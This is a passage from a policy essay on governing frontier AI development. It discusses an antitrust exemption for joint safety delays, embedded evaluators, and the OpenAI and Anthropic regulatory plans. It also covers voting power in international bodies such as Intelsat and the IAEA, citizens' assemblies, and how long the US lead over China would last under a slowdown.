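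Under the bill, a company that claims the exemption must prove it acted in good faith and for security reasons, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of its conduct serving any other purpose. It must also have internal controls to stop employees from using a rival's information for anything else. Before a joint delay, the companies must tell the Justice Department what risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop them if the delay seems likely to increase the overall danger.

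The bill's protection for joint delays has fewer limits than its sponsors' summary suggests. The summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets among the things that stay illegal. In the bill itself, that list applies to exchanges of information but not to joint delays. The rule about purposes would still bar companies from using a delay as cover for a price-fixing deal, but somebody would have to discover the deal before the rule could be enforced, and the bill keeps the companies' notices secret. The bill also requires only notice, so companies would not have to wait for the department's approval.

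Google and several technology associations support the bill, as does the Just Security article, whose writers gave the senators' offices input on it through their organisation, the Law Reform Institute. The article's comparison with cybersecurity is a good argument for the bill's information-sharing provisions, because companies mostly need reassurance that they can share information, which is probably legal already. It is a weaker argument for allowing joint delays, which might be illegal today, so the bill could be permitting something new.

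Officials responded coldly after Amodei asked for permission to coordinate. On September 15 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the companies wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. In business slang, a "moat" is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable firm.

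Ferguson is right that the combination could be very profitable, but the two requests are partly alternatives. Felstead notes that if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of danger, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. The companies would then need an exemption only for cooperation that the law didn't require.

OpenAI has leaned towards regulation. Altman said that his company needn't wait for an exemption before working on safety. That is true of anything OpenAI does alone, but it leaves open whether OpenAI could lawfully promise Anthropic to slow down. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. Such rules would settle the legal question for whatever they covered.

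Most independent experts who have commented also dislike the idea of an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned against letting officials trade competition for safety at all, since advocates of other worthy causes would soon ask for the same treatment. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a "ruse" and proposed their own way to organise safety talks.

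The exemption was still a proposal in mid-November, and Congress was due to adjourn in December, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The defence bill was probably the exemption's best chance that year, because Congress passes one annually. Even if it passed, the exemption would protect the companies only from American law. The European Commission enforces its own ban on anticompetitive agreements and could still object.

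### Who sits at the table

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to a coordination body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It has arranged for its members to share some information about safety and security, but it has no power to slow any of them down.

The forum's six members are rivals, but some also do business with each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, another member, so three of the six would lose business if Anthropic trained fewer models. All six are American. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, is not a member, and Just Security reports that no start-ups or smaller companies belong.

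The forum's members have been cautious even with one another. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This is the clearest sign that the law prevents useful work, but it isn't conclusive, because companies that distrust one another may find it convenient to blame the law. Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies from cooperating.

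Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to the whole arrangement. After Amodei's essay, he complained that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the standards and limit how fast AI develops. The Associated Press reported him as saying that the rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

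Gomez has a commercial interest here too, but standards and speed limits would affect Cohere differently. If the leading American companies slowed down and Cohere didn't, Cohere could catch up, like firm C in the earlier example. Common standards are a greater risk to Cohere, because large customers might insist that every supplier meet them, and Cohere would have to follow rules that its competitors had written around their own models and budgets. A smaller company might also miss the warnings about new attacks that the members share.

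The senators' bill would do little about this. It would let smaller companies use the exemption on the same terms as large ones, which could help a group of start-ups share warnings. But any two companies could make an agreement, and nothing would require them to admit or consult a third.

### Evaluators inside the building

Outside evaluators could give people who are not part of the talks some idea of what the companies are doing. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

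Access doesn't make evaluators independent. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told the Associated Press that the system would remain "company-controlled" until the companies' safety measures were settled and public. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can generally choose its evaluators and stop cooperating with any it finds troublesome, so an evaluator may hesitate to make serious criticisms even if nobody has asked it to keep quiet.

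Payment is an obvious worry. METR, which Anthropic agreed to admit in October, has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment reduces the financial pressure on METR, but it exists to study frontier models and still needs companies to give it access.

Evaluators can be independent even if the companies they evaluate pay them. Public companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but US law requires the audit, investors can read the result, and a public board can punish careless auditors. Embedded evaluators would have similar backing if governments required companies to admit them, as Amodei wants. California moved in this direction on September 9, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws creating a framework for independent evaluation and auditing of AI systems, The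 Star reported. OpenAI backed both laws.

Evaluators' right to publish may matter most to people outside the companies. METR's important finding that AI was nearly doubling Anthropic's rate of progress has already become public, but it supported Amodei's case for pacing. A better test would be whether evaluators could publish a report that a company had broken a promise shortly before a profitable release.

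Publishing everything, however, would reveal commercial secrets, because evaluators who worked at several companies would learn each company's release dates, costs and most promising research. Sharing this could help the companies collude, and the race model suggests that a developer who learns that a rival is close behind may cut precautions. Evaluators could avoid much of this by telling rivals only whether a company had kept its commitments. They could still publish safety failures in detail, once the company had fixed anything an attacker might exploit.

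### Safeguards on talks between rivals

The bill's supporters think abuse would be very unlikely, mainly because a company that abused the exemption would lose its protection and face the ordinary penalties. Critics have reason to want more openness from the start, because a start-up harmed by an agreement can't easily sue if the notice is secret and nobody has told it that the agreement exists.

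Public minutes would help, and the Defense Production Act already requires a transcript. The bill's sponsors have a fair reason for some secrecy, because attackers might learn from a detailed notice which models are vulnerable. But the Justice Department could withhold the technical details and still publish the names of the companies, the kind of restriction and the date it ends, though the present bill would not allow even this limited disclosure.

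Government observers could keep a discussion about security from turning to prices, but how much outsiders should trust them depends on whom they answer to. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* described a Supreme Court decision that left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward had taken direct control of the Antitrust Division, which would receive the companies' notices, without a formal announcement or consultation with the Senate. Observers from either agency might watch the companies carefully and still favour those on good terms with the President.

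Open membership would answer Gomez most directly. Any developer that accepted the same duties could join, and those that stayed outside could comment on a standard before it took effect. But a larger group would take longer to agree and have more trouble keeping secrets. Membership would also be less open in practice, since the bill treats China as one of the main threats, and American companies would be unlikely to share their defences against distillation with the developers they accuse of it.

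## Who would hold power in a public body that sets the rules?

An agreement among the leading companies would leave out start-ups, foreign developers and the public. A public body could include them, but it would also give influence over AI to whoever chooses the questions it takes up, votes on the answers, pays its staff or supplies its technical knowledge, and to anyone able to block its decisions. These people would have influence even if they had never built a model.

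A public body's formal rules don't always show who holds power in it. A country with 25% of the votes may have no more influence than one with 15%, and an adviser without a vote may have more influence than either country.

### What a vote is worth

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way to measure voting power. The method lists every combination of members whose votes could pass a measure. A member is decisive in a combination if the measure would fail without that member's vote. The member's Banzhaf index is its share of all the decisive votes on the list.

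Suppose four countries set up a body to approve AI safety rules. W has 45 votes, X has 25, and Y and Z have 15 each. The table shows which countries are decisive when a rule needs 51 votes to pass and when it needs 66.

| Countries voting yes | Votes | Decisive at 51 | Decisive at 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 70 | W, X | W, X |
| W, Y | 60 | W, Y | Rule fails |
| W, Z | 60 | W, Z | Rule fails |
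| X, Y, Z | 55 | X, Y, Z | Rule fails |
| W, X, Y | 85 | W | W, X |
| W, X, Z | 85 | W | W, X |
| W, Y, Z | 75 | W | W, Y, Z |
| All four | 100 | Nobody | W |

With a threshold of 51, W is decisive six times and X, Y and Z twice each, so W has 50% of the power and the others have 16.7% each. X gains no power from having ten more votes than Y. W can win with any one of the others, while they can win without W only if all three agree.

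With a threshold of 66, W is decisive five times out of ten, X three times, and Y and Z once each, so their shares of power are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. W's share is the same as before, but W now has a veto, because the other three have only 55 votes between them. Y and Z might have favoured a higher threshold as protection against W, but it would have cut their power by two-fifths.

The value of W's veto depends on what happens when the body can't agree. If developers may do as they like until the body passes a rule, W can use its veto to keep the race going. It can instead block everyone else's models if each release needs the body's approval.

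The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but real countries have allies. If Y and Z always voted together, they would act as one member with 30 votes. At a threshold of 51, any two of the three members could then win, so each would have a third of the power. Y and Z's combined share would stay the same, while W's would fall from a half to a third and X's would rise from a sixth to a third.

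### Who tests the models in the United States

In most American proposals for AI, power depends on who tests a model, who chooses the testers, and what happens if the model fails, rather than on weighted votes.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the White House's June 2026 executive order as focusing on voluntary clearance before release. CAISI therefore depends on developers for access to their models. The government can pressure a reluctant developer in other ways, such as through purchasing and export controls, but officials outside CAISI hold those powers.

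The White House accord of September 2026 gives the center no new powers. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). At each company, a committee of its own board will evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump would name somebody to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry, and that he suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

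According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines make broken promises easier to notice. But the companies choose the auditors, their own directors judge the results, and the President picks the overseer. Neither Congress nor the public is represented. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the accord's only sanction is moral, so the company's board decides whether to act.

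Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed much of the accord but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord acknowledges that Congress might later turn its steps into law. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reported that this possibility matters most to smaller companies, which did not help write the terms they might have to follow.

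### What OpenAI and Anthropic would give a regulator

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation, eight days apart. Both plans would require some testing. They differ most on whether the government could stop a release.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. But as Khan explains, it could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The center's influence would then depend largely on its staff and budget, which Congress and the administration control. An administration that disliked the tests could weaken them by understaffing the center, without changing the law.

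OpenAI would also have the center develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. This is practical because nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and the companies have the models and most of the people who understand them. Joint development would also give the companies a say in what counts as dangerous. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". She suggests the government could do the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors for about five frontier laboratories.

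Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests an agency that could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The framework covers risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the arrangement to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

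Anthropic also lists ways to limit such an agency. The agency might have to ask a court for each penalty. It might also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk, so that it could step in only if a developer had skipped a required report, used an unsuitable evaluator, given the evaluator too little time or access, or received a finding of significant catastrophic risk. These limits would make it harder for a president to punish a company for political reasons, but they would also move the most important judgement from the agency to the evaluator.

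The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal, and developers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient one. Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators on their rigour and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. A common fund could pay the evaluators, so that none depended on a particular developer for income. If Congress created the agency without these two measures, developers would keep much of their influence over the result.

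Both companies' plans would also exempt some developers from regulation. Anthropic's would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt, however capable its model. The exemption partly answers the complaint that regulation protects the leading companies, but it leaves a gap in safety. Khan notes that OpenAI also promises to spare start-ups but has not said where it would set the threshold or who would pay for compliance.

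The plans also differ on delay. A slow evaluation would not hold up a release for long under OpenAI's plan, but under Anthropic's an agency could penalise a developer whose evaluation was unfinished by the deadline. Sanders's bill would go further, keeping advanced development paused until a regulator was ready.

### International bodies

OpenAI's plan also argues that the United States is well placed to help shape global rules. The reasons Khan quotes include the government's classified intelligence, its expertise in cyber and biological defence, and its secure computing facilities. These are real advantages, and testers elsewhere could learn from them. But if other countries adopted American tests as the world standard, an agency answering to the US president would control the methods, and a foreign developer could fail a test that its own government had no part in designing.

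A network of national AI institutes would spread that influence a little more widely. Ten members founded it in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but can't oblige a developer to do anything. Countries with well-funded institutes have the most to contribute and therefore the most influence over the methods. China was not among the founders, so the network cannot by itself reassure China and the United States about each other's models.

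The United Nations includes both countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The experts serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without recommending particular rules. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

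That vote shows that a large majority can have little power. The United States had one vote out of more than a hundred and lost overwhelmingly, but it kept its jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. The panel can still influence which dangers governments take seriously, so the Secretary-General, who recommended the experts, has some power. Countries without frontier developers gain more from this arrangement than from most alternatives, because they at least get an assessment that neither the companies nor the United States wrote.

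China proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. As host and founder, China would have a strong influence over the staff and the agenda, much as the United States would over a system built around American tests. Developing countries might accept China's influence in exchange for technology, since Western bodies have offered most of them little more than a chance to comment.

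| Body or plan | Mandate | Who decides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI at present | Test models before release | US officials, using models that developers provide | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Internal controls and audits | Company boards, auditors they hire, and an overseer the President names | None in law |
| OpenAI's plan | Compulsory testing before release | CAISI, with methods developed alongside the companies | No power to block a release |
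| Anthropic's plan | Independent assessment of four kinds of risk | Evaluators, then a government agency and perhaps the courts | Fines and possible bans on deployment |
| Network of institutes | Shared testing methods | National institutes | None |
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | None |
| UN dialogue | Discussion | Governments, with others taking part | None |
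| China's proposed organisation | Cooperation on rules and development | Members, with the voting rules still to be agreed when China proposed it | Not specified |

### How power shifted in Intelsat

Governments have built international bodies around a technology that one country dominated. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, began under American control. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States had 61%, western European countries 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5% between them. New members would dilute these shares, but under the rules the American share could not fall below 50.6%.

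A simple majority would have let the United States decide everything alone. For the most important decisions, however, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by 12.5 percentage points. At the start that meant 73.5%, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 69.5%. The Europeans could therefore hold up such a decision if they voted together, although they had half as many votes as the Americans.

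The United States also had power through Comsat, the private company that represented it. Comsat managed the satellite system, so the member with the most votes also supplied most of the expertise. Other members accepted this because they wanted satellites and couldn't yet launch their own. But they treated the arrangement as temporary and negotiated a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973.

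The permanent agreement capped any member's vote at 40% and gradually moved management to Intelsat's own staff. A decision passed if it had the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could block the first kind of majority alone while it held more than a third of the votes, but it needed three other governors to join it to block the second.

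Each member's investment share, and therefore its vote, now depended on how much it used the system. As other countries made more international calls and broadcasts, the American share fell to around a quarter by the early 1980s. The United States remained the largest member but could no longer control the organisation. In 2000 Congress passed a law to press Intelsat to privatise, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A country that loses votes in a body may still have power over it from outside, especially if the body needs access to that country's market.

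An AI body could copy Intelsat by tying votes to investment or computing power. The United States might find such a body easy to join, because it would start with the largest share. Other countries could accept the unequal start if they received access to models or chips and a written promise that the shares would change. Intelsat's task was easier in one respect, because it sold a service its members wanted, while an AI regulator would sometimes have to tell its most powerful members to stop what they are doing.

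### Equal votes at the atomic energy agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is closer to a regulator. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Each country on its 35-member Board of Governors has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds, so no country has a veto on the Board.

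Each Board member has an equal vote, but some countries are more likely to get a seat. The outgoing Board designates 13 members, chosen mainly because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. The leading nuclear countries can therefore count on a seat every year, while others take turns. The Board began with 23 members, and nearly all the seats added since have been elected. Countries without advanced nuclear industries used their numbers to gain a larger share of the votes.

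The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, treats countries unequally. It requires those without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of all their nuclear material. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers have no such duty, although they have opened some sites voluntarily. The treaty thus preserved the advantage of countries that already had nuclear weapons. A freeze on frontier AI that let existing models stay in use could similarly preserve the advantage of the United States and China.

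The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies partly on the UN Security Council for enforcement. In February 2006, the IAEA's Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Only the Council could impose sanctions that bound every country, and any of its five permanent members could have vetoed them. If an AI agency relied on the Council in the same way, it could seek sanctions against most countries, but the United States and China, whose developers matter most, could veto any against themselves because both are permanent members.

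### Citizens chosen by lot

All of these bodies give the main decisions to governments, companies or experts. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want to give some of these decisions to ordinary people. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), they argue for a global citizens' assembly independent of both national governments and frontier laboratories. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot so that together they resemble the population, then give them time to hear evidence and discuss it.

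Landemore and Tang think the AI race resembles the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather share the stag and goes after a hare only for fear that someone else will.

An invented example shows how the fear that a rival will race can lead a laboratory to race too. Suppose two laboratories each get a payoff of 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A laboratory that sees a 50% chance of its rival slowing down expects 2 from slowing down and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If it sees a 90% chance, it expects 3.6 from slowing down and 2.9 from racing, so it slows down. The expected payoffs are equal when the chance is two-thirds.

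Landemore and Tang conclude that the laboratories need assurance more than coercion. The embedded evaluators could check whether a laboratory is keeping its pace, but Landemore argues that they cannot reassure a rival government if the laboratories engage them and set the thresholds they use. She wants a witness that all sides find credible.

This depends on the payoff of 3 for racing alone. If that payoff were 5, a laboratory would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and even a perfect witness would only confirm that the rival had slowed down and was easier to beat. Landemore and Tang believe the temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Trump appears to disagree. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If heads of government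 believe that, an assembly would have to change their minds about the danger before its assurances could help.

An assembly would also need evaluators to inspect data centres and work out why a model attacked somebody's servers, and it would meet too slowly to deal with emergencies. It is better suited to questions of value, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research and who should bear it.

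People who want a slowdown would probably gain from such an assembly. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected, 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A representative sample of Americans would start with roughly those views, although its members might change their minds as they learned more. A global assembly might start with different views.

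### Who would run the assembly?

Choosing members by lot determines only who votes. Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out a three-tier plan. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what those people want from the technology. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online, with AI moderators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, with the United Nations as the natural convener.

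The first tier would give AI companies a great deal of power, because only their products reach enough people fast enough. Their models would be used to put the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges the problem, citing an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed. Using several models would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models. The later tiers could correct the draft, though they would start from its wording.

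*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, shows how the same difficulty can arise without AI moderators. It proposes an American council of 100 representative members, who would select three "constitutions", meaning written principles for AI models to follow. They would choose from a pool that came partly from frontier laboratories, after a three-month briefing that experts in government and industry had prepared. Only the members would vote, but the people who filled the pool and wrote the briefing could rule out many choices before the council first met.

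Organisers can reduce this problem by letting members call their own witnesses and add options. Assemblies have also handled AI questions on a small scale. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents each spent about 25 hours over three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. But no company stood to lose billions of dollars from the result, so the Snohomish case is little evidence of how well an assembly would resist pressure.

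### Shapiro's objection

Ian Shapiro, also a political scientist at Yale, thinks pressure would defeat the purpose. In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (Shapiro, 2017), he argues that deliberation requires good faith, and that no institution can be designed to produce it. Rules that encourage people to seek agreement also let them hold out for a better deal. His example is a jury that must be unanimous, where one stubborn member with time to spare can wear down the others. In politics, he expects people with intense preferences and plenty of money to exploit such rules.

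Shapiro argues that if a deliberative body can only advise, it isn't clear why anyone should listen to it, but if it can make decisions, people with leverage will try to take it over. He points to the British House of Lords, which he thinks deliberated best after it lost most of its power in 1911 and became more partisan when reforms in 1999 gave it more legitimacy. He would rather have two strong parties compete for votes on programmes they must carry out if they win.

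The competition between parties that Shapiro favors is very different from a race between AI developers, since a party that loses an election can try again. But elections share the weakness he criticizes in deliberation, because parties need donors, and he calls money's role in politics a more serious threat to democracy than any lack of deliberation. An assembly member chosen by lot doesn't run a campaign, can't stand for re-election, and has no seat that a wealthy group can threaten. Several of Shapiro's examples involve politicians whose seats can be threatened, so those examples apply less well to a citizens' assembly. His jury example applies better, but an assembly can avoid that problem by voting instead of requiring everyone to agree.

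Companies could still try to influence the briefings, the public debate or the officials who receive the proposals, and they would remain after the assembly ended. *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that research on AI and democracy should focus more on lasting publics than on temporary assemblies of this kind.

### The French climate convention

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is a good test of both arguments because it dealt with large industries and expensive decisions. President Emmanuel Macron promised it after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Organisers chose 150 people by lot, balancing the group by sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of neighbourhood. Their task was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

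The members met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. They worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption and production, and questioned scientists, officials, businesses and campaigners. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into draft legislation. The full group then voted and sent the government 149 proposals. Macron had promised that these would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

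President Macron immediately rejected three of the convention's proposals, including a 4% tax on large dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Others reached parliament in a weaker form. France passed its main law based on the proposals, the Climate and Resilience Law, in August 2021. The convention had wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. The convention had also wanted a tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kilograms, but the government set the threshold at 1,800.

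Counts of how many proposals became law vary widely. In March 2021, while parliament was debating the bill, the French environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about 10% unchanged. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of citizens' assemblies, says more than 60% were implemented. Much of the difference depends on whether weakened proposals count. For example, a ban on flights that could be replaced by a train journey of two and a half hours became law, but it affected only a handful of routes. In February 2021, the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

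The convention supports Landemore's view of ordinary people. Its members learned a difficult subject, agreed on most of it, and proposed measures that would have cost powerful industries money. There is little sign that those industries captured the convention itself. Airlines, car makers and advertisers did much of their lobbying afterwards, when ministers and members of parliament were deciding which measures to keep. Shapiro was right to warn about intense and well-funded interests, but the French case suggests that they don't need to capture an assembly if they can lobby the politicians who decide what happens to its proposals.

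His point about advisory bodies fits the French case more directly. The members had only Macron's promise, which no court could enforce, and the government decided whether he had kept it. The government had also set the subject and the target before they met, so they could debate how to cut emissions but not by how much. An AI assembly asked how to make rapid development safe would similarly have no say in whether development should be rapid.

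The French convention had no binding power, so it can't show what would happen to an assembly that did. One compromise would be to require parliament to vote on each proposal as written, within a fixed time, and to publish its reasons for any rejection. Elected politicians would keep the final decision, but they could no longer weaken a proposal without first voting against the original.

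## Which countries gain and which lose when development is slowed?

An American law or regulator could slow developers in the United States but not their Chinese rivals, so the United States would lose some of its lead if it slowed down alone. If both countries slowed down together, the American lead might stay the same, which China has less reason to want than the United States does.

### How far ahead is the United States?

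*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Measured gaps are similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind.

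The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the task. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models got through 28.5. In 41 attempts at a harder kind of attack, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

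People also disagree about which way the gap is moving. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British testers had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the performance difference at around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But a difference in scores is hard to convert into months, because the last few points on a test may take the longest to gain. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls on chips.

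The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it had computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

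Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity, measured by electricity, at about 11%. Its share of actual computing is probably lower, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same amount of electricity. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

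Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with a fraction of the chips. If they did this mainly through their own research, the United States would soon lose its lead by slowing down, but if they relied on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

### How long would the lead last?

Suppose the United States leads China by 8 months and halves its pace. If China continues at its normal pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months.

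Now suppose 40% of China's progress depends on the American pace. Halving that pace would cut this part of China's progress from 0.4 to 0.2 months per month and leave the other 0.6 unchanged. China would move at 0.8 of its normal speed, gain only 0.3 months on the United States each month, and take 8/0.3, or about 27 months, to catch up.

In general, let L be the lead, p the American pace as a fraction of normal, and d the share of China's progress that depends on it. China's pace is (1 − d) + dp. Subtracting the American pace, p, leaves (1 − d)(1 − p), which is how fast the gap closes. The lead therefore lasts:

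L / [(1 − d)(1 − p)]

The table uses the same 8-month lead.

| Share of China's progress that depends on the American pace | Lead lasts, with the US at half speed | Lead lasts, with the US halted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 8 months |
| 40% | 27 months | 13 months |
| Two-thirds | 48 months | 24 months |
| All | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

Running American AI development at half speed for 27 months would set it back about 13 months, as much as halting it for 13 months. A gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period. A country that slows alone has a fixed amount of delay to use, so it has to decide when the time would be most useful.

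In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. These estimates imply that between one-third and two-thirds of China's progress depends on the United States.

The formula may overstate how long the United States would keep its lead during a halt. American models would stay on sale, so Chinese developers could keep distilling them and might slow down only once they had nothing better to copy. In that case, China would catch up sooner than the table shows but would then find it harder to pull ahead.

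### The case for slowing down alone

*America First*, a blog post written after the employees' letter on pacing, discusses whether the United States could slow AI everywhere without a treaty. If Chinese progress follows American progress, rules for a few American companies might be nearly as effective as a global agreement and much quicker to arrange.

The post's evidence is, by its own description, mostly "a few interesting tweets", including one researcher's rough guess at how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, as The Decoder reported. Even if he is right about that model, we wouldn't know how much of China's progress would stop without American models to copy. Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use. Measuring how much of each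 foreign model comes from American ones, as the post suggests, would be very useful because the table's answers range from 8 months to never.

It also suggests that American companies could slow the release of new abilities while continuing to improve their models internally. This would preserve the American lead by giving Chinese developers less to distil. But it wouldn't slow the companies' internal automated research, which worries Amodei and many of the letter's signatories, and outsiders would know less about that research.

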